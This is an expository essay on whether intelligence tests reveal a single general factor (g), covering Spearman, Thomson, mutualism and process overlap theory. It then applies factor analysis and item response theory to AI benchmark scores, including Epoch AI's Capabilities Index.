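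| | Arithmetic | Rotation | Digit span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Rotation | | | 0.30 |

There are three ways to divide four tests into two pairs. For each, multiply the two correlations:

$$0.56 \times 0.30 = 0.48 \times 0.35 = 0.40 \times 0.42 = 0.168$$

The products are equal because each one multiplies the same four loadings. If vocabulary and arithmetic shared another influence, such as a good teacher, their correlation might rise to 0.70. The first product would then be 0.21, and the products would no longer be equal. According to *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025), Spearman calculated the differences between such products, known as tetrads, throughout his tables and took values near zero as a sign of a general factor. For the four school subjects of 1904, the products are about 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47, which are close but not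 equal.

In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916), the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that correlations could pass Spearman's tests when no general factor existed. He used dice to generate imaginary boys' scores on ten "tests". Each score was the total of certain dice, and some dice counted towards several tests. For example, one test used 20 dice and another used 21, and they shared five, so their expected correlation was $5/\sqrt{20 \times 21} \approx 0.24$. Of the 145 dice thrown for each boy, 109 counted towards only one test and 36 towards more than one, but none towards more than five of the ten.

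Thomson and his students threw 5,220 dice to generate test scores for 36 imaginary boys. The tests shared no general factor, but their correlations passed Spearman's criterion for one. Thomson also constructed a set of tests that did share a general factor, and calculated that the two sets of expected correlations differed by only 0.016 on average. It would take more than a thousand subjects even to begin to tell them apart. He warned readers not to conclude that general ability was a fiction, since he had shown only that Spearman's calculations couldn't establish whether it existed.

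He had arranged the shared dice by hand, however, and a sceptic could reply that nature was unlikely to be so obliging. In his later sampling theory he left the overlap to chance. Suppose the mind contains $N$ independent elements, and a person who is strong in one is no more likely to be strong in another. Test $i$ draws on a random proportion $p_i$ of them, and the score is their total. Two tests will share about $p_i p_j N$ elements, so their expected correlation is

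$$r_{ij} = \frac{p_i p_j N}{\sqrt{p_i N \times p_j N}} = \sqrt{p_i p_j}$$

In one example, vocabulary draws on 64 percent of the elements, arithmetic on 49 percent, rotation on 36 percent and digit span on 25 percent. With 1,000 elements, vocabulary uses 640 and arithmetic 490, and they share about 314, which gives a correlation of $314/560 = 0.56$. The square roots of the four proportions are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, so every correlation in the table and all three products are the same as before. Someone who has only the correlations can't tell whether one cause or a thousand produced them.

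Tredoux thinks Thomson merely cut general ability into pieces and gave the pieces another name. If any element can help with any test, each one is a little bit of general ability, "a gaggle of little gs". Tredoux has a point, since a person's total over all 1,000 elements correlates with the four tests at exactly 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and so behaves just like $g$. But two people can have the same total while being strong in entirely different elements, and there may be no single change in the brain that would raise the total by much. Whether general ability is one thing or a total of many separate elements therefore matters to anyone hoping to find the physical basis of intelligence or to increase it.

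### The case for g

The general factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in test scores, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. The figure depends partly on the statistical method. In the four-test example, the squared loadings average 0.435, so the factor accounts for 43.5 percent of the variation. The first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation, would account for about 57 percent in the same data because it also includes some of the variation specific to each test.

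Kovacs and Conway stress that a general factor is mathematically necessary whenever all the correlations between test scores are positive, so the positive correlations are what need explaining. But mathematics doesn't require the correlations to be positive, or the factor to be as large as it is.

The general factor also doesn't depend much on who wrote the tests. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, cites research in which general factors from independently constructed sets of tests correlated above 0.95. This is good evidence against the view that each set of tests produces its own arbitrary $g$. It doesn't help to choose between Spearman and Thomson, though, because two large sets of tests that sampled the same 1,000 elements would both estimate the same total.

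People with higher $g$ scores tend to do better at school and at work, earn more and live longer, so the tests must measure more than skill at taking tests. But an index can predict well without being a cause, and narrower abilities improve on its predictions, as *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) points out.

Researchers have found something similar in other animals. In 2003 Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks, and mice that learned one quickly tended to learn the others quickly. A single factor accounted for 38 percent of the variation. Schooling and familiarity with exams can't explain the pattern in mice, so they probably don't entirely explain the human one. However, a factor that ranks mice against each other doesn't show how a mouse compares with a person. That comparison would require tests that both could take, and a reason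 to think the tests measured the same thing in each.

$g$ describes differences between people. Kovacs and Conway imagine the last survivor of a meteor strike, who could still think but would have no $g$, because there would be nobody to compare them with. A $g$ score gives a person's standing in a particular population, not an absolute amount of something, as a temperature in kelvins does, and it doesn't automatically extend to animals or machines.

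### A summary or a cause

Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, contrast two interpretations of the general factor. It could be a cause, like temperature, or a summary, like an economic index. Test scores alone can fit either interpretation.

Brain damage can impair spatial ability and leave verbal ability intact, and in other patients it does the reverse. We wouldn't expect this if $g$ were an ability that people use both to define words and to rotate shapes. Kovacs and Conway consider this pattern strong evidence against a single general ability at work inside each person.

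They also cite the Flynn effect, the rise in test scores from one generation to the next. The gains have been as large as 15 IQ points per generation on tests of abstract reasoning, but only 2 or 3 points in half a century on vocabulary and mental arithmetic. If one underlying quantity had increased, all the scores should have risen roughly in line with their loadings.

Defenders of $g$ can answer that brain injuries and rising scores affect narrower abilities, not $g$ itself. The American psychologist Arthur Jensen, one of its leading defenders, also denied that $g$ was an ability or a process. He suspected that it reflected a property of the whole brain, such as the speed of mental operations. A local injury is no evidence against that, because it could impair some abilities without changing the property. But researchers would still have to identify the property. The condition of the brain's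 white matter, a promising candidate, explains only about 10 percent of the variation in $g$, and speed explains only part of it. Over a century after Spearman, nobody has identified a single cause that most researchers accept.

### Abilities that help one another

The lack of candidates for a single cause matters more because there is another possible explanation, which van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues proposed in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006). They ask the reader to imagine measuring the water quality, plants and animals of many small lakes. If lakes that scored well on one measure tended to score well on the others, a general factor would appear. Ecologists wouldn't need a "mental energy" of lakes to explain it, because the parts of an ecosystem affect one another. Likewise, a better memory helps a child develop better strategies for solving problems, and those strategies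 make memory more efficient.

In this theory, called mutualism, each ability $x_i$ grows according to

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1 - \frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{M_{ij}\, x_j x_i}{K_i}$$

- $a_i$ is the speed at which the ability grows.
- $K_i$ is the level it would reach without help from the others, which depends on genes and environment.
- $M_{ij}$ is how much ability $j$ helps ability $i$.

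Growth stops when $x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij} x_j$. If there are only two abilities and each helps the other with a strength of 0.2, a child whose limits are both 3 ends up at 3.75 on both. If the first limit were 4, the child would reach 4.79 on the first ability and 3.96 on the second, even though the second limit was still 3. In a population where the two limits were equally variable and uncorrelated, the final abilities would correlate at about 0.38.

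Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people, each with 16 abilities. The abilities had unrelated limits, and the coupling between each pair was only 0.05. The final scores correlated at about 0.5, and a single general factor fitted them well. In this version of the model, the correlations are mathematically identical to those produced by one common cause with equal loadings, so giving the same adults more tests of the same kind wouldn't distinguish coupling from a common cause.

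Watching people develop might show whether $g$ or mutualism better explains why abilities rise together. If $g$ is the cause, abilities rise because $g$ rises, and they don't directly influence each other. Under mutualism, abilities help each other grow, so a child with a large vocabulary should later make bigger gains in reasoning, and a child who reasons well should make bigger gains in vocabulary. Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, tested 785 people aged 14 to 25, retested 566 of them about a year and a half later, and found both effects. The mutualism model fitted better than a $g$ model, and better than the older theory that reasoning builds knowledge but not the reverse, even after a penalty for its extra complexity.

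That is evidence for mutualism, though the study had only two tests and two occasions, and an unmeasured influence such as a stimulating school could have contributed to both kinds of gain. Other results are less favourable. If abilities start out unrelated and become linked through development, the general factor should grow stronger during childhood. Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey (2025), in *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g*, followed 17,979 American children and found that loadings on the general factor stayed much the same, while most of the loadings on specific factors rose. Most of the linking could happen before school, but that would need evidence. A 2026 study of 160 Chinese schoolchildren reported that learning and reasoning reinforced each other, but a reanalysis, *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, disputes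 this.

The most recent work suggests that none of the simple models describes growth very well. *Beyond Structure and Change*, from October 2026, found that $g$ describes the abilities children have attained but doesn't by itself organise change within each child. The influences between abilities also varied with age, so a mutualism model would need different couplings at different stages.

A training experiment could distinguish the theories more clearly. If training improves one ability, the others should not change under a pure $g$ theory, but should improve a little over the following months under mutualism. In the 16-ability simulation, raising one ability's limit by one unit would raise that ability by 1.14 and each of the others by 0.19. Training studies usually find weak transfer, limited to related skills. This is a problem for any theory with strong links between all abilities,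 but a network with few, weak links can still produce the positive manifold.

### Attention as a bottleneck

Thomson never said what his elements were, which made his theory hard to test. Jensen and the psychologist Hans Eysenck nevertheless objected that some very narrow tests have high loadings on $g$, though they presumably draw on few elements. They also objected that repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards, though the two tasks seem to share almost all their elements. Van der Maas and colleagues question how solid these findings are.

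Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory attributes the correlations between test scores to shared mental processes. Defining a word takes verbal skills and rotating a shape takes spatial ones, but both also take executive processes, which are used to keep a goal in mind, hold information ready and ignore distractions. Many kinds of test need some of these executive processes, so scores on all tests correlate. Verbal tests also share verbal processes, so their scores correlate more strongly with each other.

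The executive processes act as a bottleneck. Suppose someone has a 90 percent chance of meeting a puzzle's spatial demands and a 50 percent chance of keeping track of its steps. If the puzzle requires both and they are independent, the chance of a correct answer is $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$, or 45 percent. Perfect spatial skill would raise it only to 50 percent. A person with weak executive processes will therefore fail many different tests for similar reasons, while someone with strong ones will be limited by the specific skill each test requires.

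This leads to predictions that don't follow from a simple $g$ theory. Tests that demand more attention and working memory should load more heavily on $g$, and different kinds of test should correlate more strongly among low scorers than among high scorers. Damage to the frontal areas that support executive processes should impair performance on many tests, whereas damage elsewhere may impair performance on only one kind.

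In a later article, Kovacs and Conway (2019) argue that a general factor gives an "illusion of explanation", because it redescribes the correlations without supplying a psychological cause. They treat IQ as an index of many specific abilities. Linda Gottfredson, an American psychologist who defends $g$, argued in *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies* (2016) that their theory supports $g$ theory instead of opposing it. The dispute is partly over words. If performance on every hard test turned out to depend mostly on a handful of executive processes, some people would say that scientists had explained $g$ and others that they had explained it away. That result would fit Spearman's "group of functions", but not an essence that is literally one thing.

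### How many abilities?

The American psychologist Louis Thurstone thought Spearman had been too quick to give priority to a general factor. In 1938 he proposed several separate "primary mental abilities", including verbal comprehension, number, space, memory and reasoning. Tests of the same kind correlate more strongly with each other than with tests of other kinds, which a single factor can't explain.

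Thurstone also used the fact that different sets of factors can produce the same correlations. Suppose any two verbal tests correlate at 0.65, any two spatial tests do too, and a verbal test correlates with a spatial one at 0.33. One description gives every test a loading of 0.7 on a general factor, and gives verbal tests a loading of 0.4 and spatial tests −0.4 on a second factor. A verbal and a spatial test then correlate at $0.7^2 - 0.4^2 = 0.33$. But if we rotate both axes by 45 degrees, verbal tests load 0.78 on one factor and 0.21 on the other, and spatial tests do the opposite. The new factors look like a verbal and a spatial ability, with no general factor, and they produce exactly the same correlations.

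Thurstone originally assumed that his abilities were uncorrelated, but the data did not support this. In the example, if each kind of test is to load only on its own ability, the two abilities must correlate at $0.33/0.65 \approx 0.51$. With several abilities, these correlations can produce a general factor. Thurstone eventually accepted correlated abilities, and Spearman's factor returned as an explanation of the correlations among abilities rather than directly among tests.

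Most psychologists now use a compromise called the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model. It has narrow abilities at the bottom, broad ones in the middle and $g$ at the top. Two of the broad abilities are fluid reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems, and crystallised knowledge, which they acquire through learning. Fluid reasoning peaks in early adulthood while knowledge tends to keep growing, which is a good reason to separate them. Much of the model's support comes from a 1993 book in which the American psychologist John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 sets of test data.

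The hierarchy summarises a huge amount of evidence, but it doesn't establish that anything corresponds to its top level. Kovacs and Conway note that one can always remove $g$ and let the broad abilities correlate. John Horn, one of the psychologists the model is named after, accepted the broad abilities but rejected $g$. Someone who wants to know what a particular person is good at will learn more from the middle level.

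Howard Gardner moved much further away from Spearman's view. His theory of multiple intelligences, published in 1983, includes musical, bodily and interpersonal intelligence alongside the verbal and logical kinds. He looked for abilities that brain damage could destroy separately, that appeared in isolation in prodigies, and that had a plausible evolutionary history, rather than relying on correlations. These criteria are sensible, and they address a question that correlations can't answer, because two abilities can depend on different parts of the brain even if people who are good at one tend to be good at the other.

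The evidence that Gardner's intelligences are independent is poor. In 2006, Beth Visser and colleagues gave 200 adults two tests for each of his eight intelligences, and most of the tests with a strong cognitive component loaded on $g$. Bodily and some musical abilities were more separate from $g$. Gardner objected that such tests rely too much on language and logic, but without better tests his theory is hard to check. Spearman's results from schoolboys partly support both views, since he estimated that musical ability was about half general and half specific.

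Robert Sternberg defined intelligence functionally, as success in one's own life, and divided it into analytical, creative and practical abilities. He argued that ordinary tests measure mainly the analytical kind. In a study he led in American colleges, adding tests of creative and practical ability to admissions tests and school grades improved predictions of students' college grades, which suggests that ordinary tests miss something useful. Gottfredson replied in 2003 that the evidence for a distinct practical intelligence was thin and that Sternberg had underrated the evidence for $g$. People may well differ in practical know-how, but better predictions of grades are not enough to show that it is a separate ability comparable in breadth to $g$.

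### Gould's charge of reification

The best-known attack on $g$ came from the American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981) accused Spearman and his successors of treating a mathematical abstraction as a real thing. He pointed out that over ten years his own age, the population of Mexico, the price of Swiss cheese, his pet turtle's weight and the average distance between galaxies had all increased. These measures would therefore correlate strongly and yield a large first principal component, despite having no common cause. He also drew on Thurstone's rotations, arguing that if turning the axes can make $g$ disappear, it can't be a real object discovered through mathematics.

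Gould was right that a factor isn't automatically a cause. His example is less damaging than it looks, since those quantities correlate only because they all rise with time. Time can't explain the correlations among adults' scores on tests taken in the same month, so those need some other explanation. The rotation argument also doesn't account for the fact that Thurstone's abilities still correlated after he rotated the axes. Carroll and Jensen both made similar replies. Jensen added that scientists often infer unseen causes from patterns in their data, and that this is an error only if the inference is bad.

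That is fair, but defenders of $g$ still have to identify the cause independently of the test scores. Tredoux replies that if reifying $g$ is a mistake, so is reifying each of Thomson's many elements. This objection applies to anyone who insists that the elements exist, but not to Thomson's 1916 argument, which required only that they were possible.

### Fifty-two signatures

Legg and Hutter quote, as a mainstream view, a statement by 52 experts that came out of the public dispute over *The Bell Curve*. That 1994 book, by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray, linked IQ to social class and discussed differences between racial groups. Gottfredson thought the press was misrepresenting what researchers believed, and drafted "Mainstream Science on Intelligence", which appeared in the *Wall Street Journal* that December. Its definition of intelligence includes "catching on" and working out what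 to do. According to the statement, intelligence tests measure this ability well.

Gottfredson had invited 131 researchers to sign. Of the 100 who replied in time, 48 declined. By her account, seven said that the statement didn't represent the mainstream, eleven didn't know whether it did, and thirty gave other reasons. The signatories included Jensen, Eysenck, Carroll and Raymond Cattell, who first distinguished fluid from crystallised intelligence.

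The signatures show that the definition had serious support, but they are a poor measure of how much. The statement contained 25 conclusions, including several on heredity and group differences, and nobody could sign the definition alone, so some who declined may have had no objection to it. The definition is also compatible with most of the theories described here. A "very general mental capability" could be one property of the brain, or it could be what people have when a large number of processes all work well, so even Thomson could have accepted the wording.

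Critics of the general factor had reason to worry about how others would use a single number. Alfred Binet designed his 1905 test to find French schoolchildren who needed extra help. He did not regard the result as a fixed, inborn quantity, but Henry Goddard and Lewis Terman treated it as one in the United States. Supporters of eugenics used low scores to argue for sterilising people, and opponents of immigration used the army results that alarmed Boring's readers to argue for restricting it.

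They had inferred a single cause from a summary of test scores, and then concluded that this cause was inherited and that no schooling could change it. Each step needed its own evidence, because even a real, single $g$ might respond to education, and a collection of unrelated abilities could all be strongly heritable. The history is a good reason to ask for that evidence before anyone acts on a score, but it doesn't show which explanation of the positive manifold is correct. The same puzzle arises with mice that learn one maze quickly and then do well at an unrelated task, although their scores have had no political use.

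## The general factor in AI benchmark scores

Researchers have looked for a general factor in AI systems by applying the psychologists' methods to a table of benchmark scores. Each row is an AI model instead of a person, and each column is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) instead of a mental test. One column might hold scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and another scores on SWE-bench Verified, where models fix bugs in real software. If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, the benchmarks form a positive manifold and a general factor appears.

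But AI models differ from the people who take psychologists' tests. Companies release several versions of the same model in a year, and most companies train their models on much the same text from the internet. They also work to raise scores on the benchmarks that customers and journalists watch, while few people prepare that extensively for a psychologist's test.

### One large factor in most samples

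In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed the scores of 29 language models and found three factors, including one for comprehension. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, the psychologist who defined intelligence as a capacity to achieve novel goals, analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 benchmarks. They found that scores on all the benchmarks were positively correlated, a pattern called a positive manifold, and that a general factor accounted for about 66 percent of the variation.

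Later writers disagree about what Ilić and Gignac called this factor. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the name as "Artificial General Ability". Krakauer gives it as "Artificial General Achievement", and adds that Ilić and Gignac likened it to crystallised knowledge and found little evidence of fluid reasoning. The difference matters because a general factor in achievement might mean only that some models have learned more in every area. The title of Ilić and Gignac's paper leaves both options open with the phrase "intelligence or achievement".

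Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, measures how similarly benchmarks rank models. Across 17 benchmarks (15, according to its description of the method), the median rank correlation between two benchmarks is 0.73. The figure is 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two tests of mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of models with at least eight benchmark scores. The first component captured about half the variance. The twelve benchmarks that contribute most to it have weights between 0.19 and 0.30, although they cover subjects as different as coding, science and mathematics. Few models have scores on every benchmark, so Epoch AI filled each gap with an estimate from the five most similar cases. This method is reasonable, but it can make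 similar models look more alike than they are.

Other samples give larger figures. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found a single factor that accounted for 75 percent of the variance. Every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models. Among the 19 that had results on all five of his core benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90 percent of the variance.

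Most of these shares are above the 40 to 60 percent typical of human tests, but this doesn't mean machines are more general than people. A factor's share depends on how widely the test-takers differ. If a psychologist tested toddlers and professors together, one factor would account for nearly all the variation in scores, because the professors would score higher on every test. The 19 models also vary widely in ability. The weakest is Llama 2 70B Chat, which Meta released in July 2023, and the strongest include OpenAI's o1-preview, which came out more than a year later.

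### Later, larger and trained on the same text

Release dates alone can produce high correlations, because scores that rise over the same period will correlate even if they are unrelated, as the weight of Gould's turtle did with the price of Swiss cheese. Suppose two skills are unrelated, but developers raise the average score on each by 10 points a year. Models come out at a steady rate for three years, and each model's two scores vary independently around the average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The two skills will correlate at 0.75 across all the models, but at only 0.02 among models released in the same three months.

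Epoch AI acknowledges the problem. One of its benchmarks, METR Time Horizons, has results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Scores on benchmarks with results from a narrower period may correlate less with each other.

Krakauer tried to remove the effect of time. For each benchmark he fitted a straight line to the scores by release date, then analysed how far each model lay above or below the line. The lines accounted for between 47 and 72 percent of the variation in scores. The remaining differences still correlated across benchmarks at 0.71 on average, compared with 0.82 for the original scores, and the first component captured 77 percent of their variation. So in this sample, the trend over time makes the general factor look stronger but doesn't fully explain it.

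Model size is another likely source of the general factor. A company often releases a large model and a cheaper small one together, and the large one usually beats the small one at nearly everything. Kearns examined this in a large set of results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, using 19 groups of puzzles from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. The average rank correlation between two groups was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score expected from each model's number of parameters.

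In the same data, one factor accounted for 72 percent of the variance that the puzzles shared. Kearns argues that this factor is a stand-in for model size. That claim is stronger than the data support, since size explained only about 47 percent of the differences in models' scores on the factor.

Kearns's preferred analysis includes size as a cause of the models' abilities and transforms the scores, stretching differences near the top and bottom of each scale. It produces two large factors in place of the dominant one, accounting for 41 and 36 percent of the shared variance, and a smaller factor accounting for 14 percent. The transformation, rather than the inclusion of size, seems to have split the dominant factor, because the results were almost identical (41, 37 and 14 percent) when Kearns applied the transformation and left size out. Whether these data contain one big factor or two therefore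 depends partly on how the analyst prepares them.

Training data could also contribute, if some models learn from more of it than others. If all models learned from exactly the same text, the text couldn't explain why one model beats another. But a developer who collects twice as much of the internet gets more chemistry, more computer code and more history. Its model will improve in all three subjects even if knowing one doesn't help with the others. Thomson's imaginary boys similarly did well on several tests because the tests shared some of the same dice.

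Krakauer removes the effect of time and Kearns removes the effect of size. Neither removes both, so neither shows how much correlation would remain if time and size were both held constant, though some probably would.

Even if size did explain most of the factor, the finding would have some value. Developers know a model's size without testing the model, and they can change it, whereas psychologists can't do both with any proposed cause of $g$. However, greater size could improve many separate skills at once, as giving up smoking improves the health of several organs.

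### Has the factor weakened?

Krakauer argues that the general factor in AI has already risen and fallen. He grouped models by release date and analysed each group's scores on four benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and coding. Among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, the first component captured 92 percent of the variance in scores. It captured 80 percent among seven models from the next six months, and 64 percent among the four models that followed. The last period began with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

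Krakauer's explanation is that developers first took the same approach, training bigger models on more data, and then began to specialise. This is plausible, but four models are too few to support it. If four models had random, unrelated scores on four benchmarks, the first component would still capture about 60 percent of the variance on average, because four points can differ in so few ways. He concedes that the last period has too few models for a statistical test.

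He has better evidence from the two middle periods, with seven models in each. With GPQA Diamond included as a fifth benchmark, the share of variation explained by the first component fell from 92 percent in the earlier period to 77 percent in the later one. Both figures are far above what chance would produce, but the drop could have other causes. If the later models were closer together in overall ability, the general factor would have had less variation to explain. Scores on some benchmarks were also close to the maximum. Once most models score above 90 percent on a test, the few points separating them may mostly reflect luck and mistakes in the answer key.

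Krakauer also claims that the general factor hides trade-offs. After he removed it from the five-benchmark scores, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, which he took to mean that models gain some skills at the expense of others. Most of this pattern results from subtracting the factor. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in it, so each model's five leftover scores had to add up to about zero, and a model with a positive leftover on one benchmark had to have negative leftovers on others. When five leftovers add up to zero and vary equally, their correlations must average −0.25. Krakauer's averaged −0.24.

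After the general factor was removed, competition mathematics scores correlated with graduate-level science scores (0.59), and school arithmetic scores with coding scores (0.53). This suggests that models have different strengths, but it doesn't show that improving one skill damages another, because a developer could raise all five scores without changing these correlations.

### Deep or contingent

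Epoch AI offers two possible explanations for a general factor that remains after correcting for time and size. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can improve models only by raising that ability. In a "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities that each take separate work to improve, but all the scores rise because customers want models that can do everything and developers therefore work on every ability.

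The deep explanation treats intelligence in AI models as one underlying thing. In the contingent explanation, models that score well across benchmarks are like pupils at a rich school that hires excellent teachers in every subject. These pupils would do better than others at both history and physics, even if learning history had never helped anyone with physics.

AI has looked like each of these worlds at different times. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, could do nothing else. Language models learned to predict the next piece of ordinary web text, and then overtook specialised programs on many language tasks that nobody had trained them for individually.

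Epoch AI looked for further evidence in the second principal component. Benchmarks where a model operates a computer or works through a long task have positive weights on this component, while some vision tests and the hardest mathematics have negative weights. A colleague of the analyst saw these weights and said, "it's Claude." The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness".

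At the time, Anthropic was concentrating on models that could write software and carry out tasks on their own, and those models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. If developers could only raise one general ability, a company's priorities shouldn't affect which kinds of tasks its models do best. Epoch AI therefore counts Claudiness as a little evidence for the contingent world.

The second component, Claudiness, was barely larger than one would expect from random data, and filling in missing scores from similar models may have made the Claude models look more alike. Its negative weights also mean less than they seem to, because principal components must be uncorrelated with each other. When all the weights in the first are positive, some in the second must be negative. A Claude model could be good at mathematics and still score high on Claudiness, as long as it was even better at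 using a computer. Even so, the extremes divide so neatly by company that the pattern is hard to attribute to chance.

Epoch AI suggests a more direct test, which is to find a benchmark that measures something unusual, make sure that no model has trained on it, and see whether its scores follow the general factor. They should in a deep world but not in a contingent one, where nobody has paid for that skill. Secret training data is a problem here too, because outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also get more attention, so the unusual benchmarks that become famous aren't a fair sample.

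Haznitrama and colleagues came close to running this test. They gave ten models from 2025 adapted versions of three tests that psychologists use on people: Raven's matrices, which involve completing a pattern of shapes; a search for hidden tokens that requires keeping track of which boxes are empty; and a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning. A model's average on all three correlated at 0.86 with its average on 11 ordinary benchmarks, as the deep explanation predicts. But scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices, a standard measure of fluid reasoning in people, correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09.

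With at most ten models, a correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true value from about −0.6 to 0.7. The low correlation may also reflect how well the models interpret images more than how well they reason, since they did worse on picture versions of all three tests than on written ones. Picture puzzles did seem to have something in common, because scores on the same Raven's test correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, though across only six models.

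An experiment on a single model would be more convincing than another correlation. A developer could train one model heavily on, say, contract law, and then test it on chemistry, chess and computer repair. Broad gains would favour the deep explanation, while gains in law alone would favour the contingent one. Epoch AI notes that developers are buying a lot of specialised training material for particular industries, which would be strange if only one general ability mattered. But this doesn't settle the question, because training on one industry's tasks might also help with many others.

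The answer affects what to expect from further investment. If the world is contingent, models can still improve at everything, but Epoch AI points out that somebody has to pay for each improvement separately.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Whichever explanation is right, a strong first component makes it practical to summarise each model by one number. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* does this with results from 41 benchmarks, so that people can compare models released years apart. Such models may have no benchmark in common, because new benchmarks replace old ones that have become too easy.

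Epoch AI solves this problem with item response theory, a method that educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. In its simplest form, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score}(m, b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

- $C_m$ is the model's capability, which is its index score.
- $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale.
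- $\alpha_b$ is the slope, which determines how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 140 should score 27 percent, one with 150 should score 50 percent, and one with 170 should score 88 percent. The calculation estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together. A model gets a high capability estimate by doing well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as hard if capable models do badly on it. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that share tests with each of them, just as two chess players who have never met can be compared through their opponents.

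Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The scale has no maximum, and zero has no special meaning. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, beating GPT-6 Astra's 169. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 later that month.

The formula gives each model a single number, so it assumes that capability is one quantity rather than testing whether it is. The evidence for this assumption is that the formula's predictions are close to most models' actual scores. The formula also implies that the more capable of two models should have the higher expected score on every benchmark, so the index can only treat a reversal of that order as noise.

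Some model rankings reverse from one subject to another. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167.

These figures predate a change of method that Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, describes as giving better-justified estimates of uncertainty. The new method gives the probability that one model is more capable than another. Bogaart and colleagues give Astra a 72 percent probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99 percent probability for Fable 5.1. The 99 percent means that Astra almost certainly has a higher value of $C_m$ than Fable 5.1, if there is such a value, but not that someone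 who needs software written should choose Astra.

Perfect scores are also a problem for the index, because no finite capability gives an expected score of 100 percent. The analyst has to replace 100 percent with a slightly lower score, and the choice can change the capability estimate substantially. In the example above, 99 percent corresponds to a capability 46 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.9 percent to one 69 points above it. Tim H (2026) raised this problem in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, soon after the new version appeared. It will matter more as models get perfect scores on more benchmarks.

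### Why people don't fit on the same axis

The index compares models with each other. Its formula gives each test-taker a single capability number, which cannot fit the results of both people and models. If an ordinary person beats a model on visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI, the formula predicts that the person will also beat it on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Most people score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI, but skilled people without the relevant scientific training score 22 percent on GPQA Diamond, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. Many models do poorly on the puzzles and well on the science questions, and the best model scores about 95 percent on GPQA Diamond.

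One way to keep a single axis is to drop the benchmarks that don't fit it. A version of the index that included people used a single axis, but only after leaving out eight benchmarks that people find easy, so it excluded the tests on which people do best.

A more ambitious version, from September 2026, describes each test-taker by four abilities instead of one. The test-takers include nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. Each benchmark weights the four abilities differently, and the expected score depends on whether the weighted total exceeds the benchmark's difficulty. Strength in one ability can therefore make up for weakness in another. The analysts named each ability after the benchmarks that depend on it most.

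- Fluid intelligence: abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. At the end of August, the best models had probably passed the average person but not experts.
- Scientific knowledge and reasoning: GPQA, FrontierMath and tests of chemistry and biology. The best models were ahead of every human group, partly because these tests reward remembering facts from a whole field.
- Agentic capabilities: long pieces of work, such as freelance jobs and software projects. The best models were about level with a skilled generalist.
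- Legacy question answering: older tests such as BoolQ. People seem to lead, but nobody has run the tests that define this axis on the newest models.

The first of these comparisons may be out of date, since it was made before GPT-6 Astra and its successors scored 99 or 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3.

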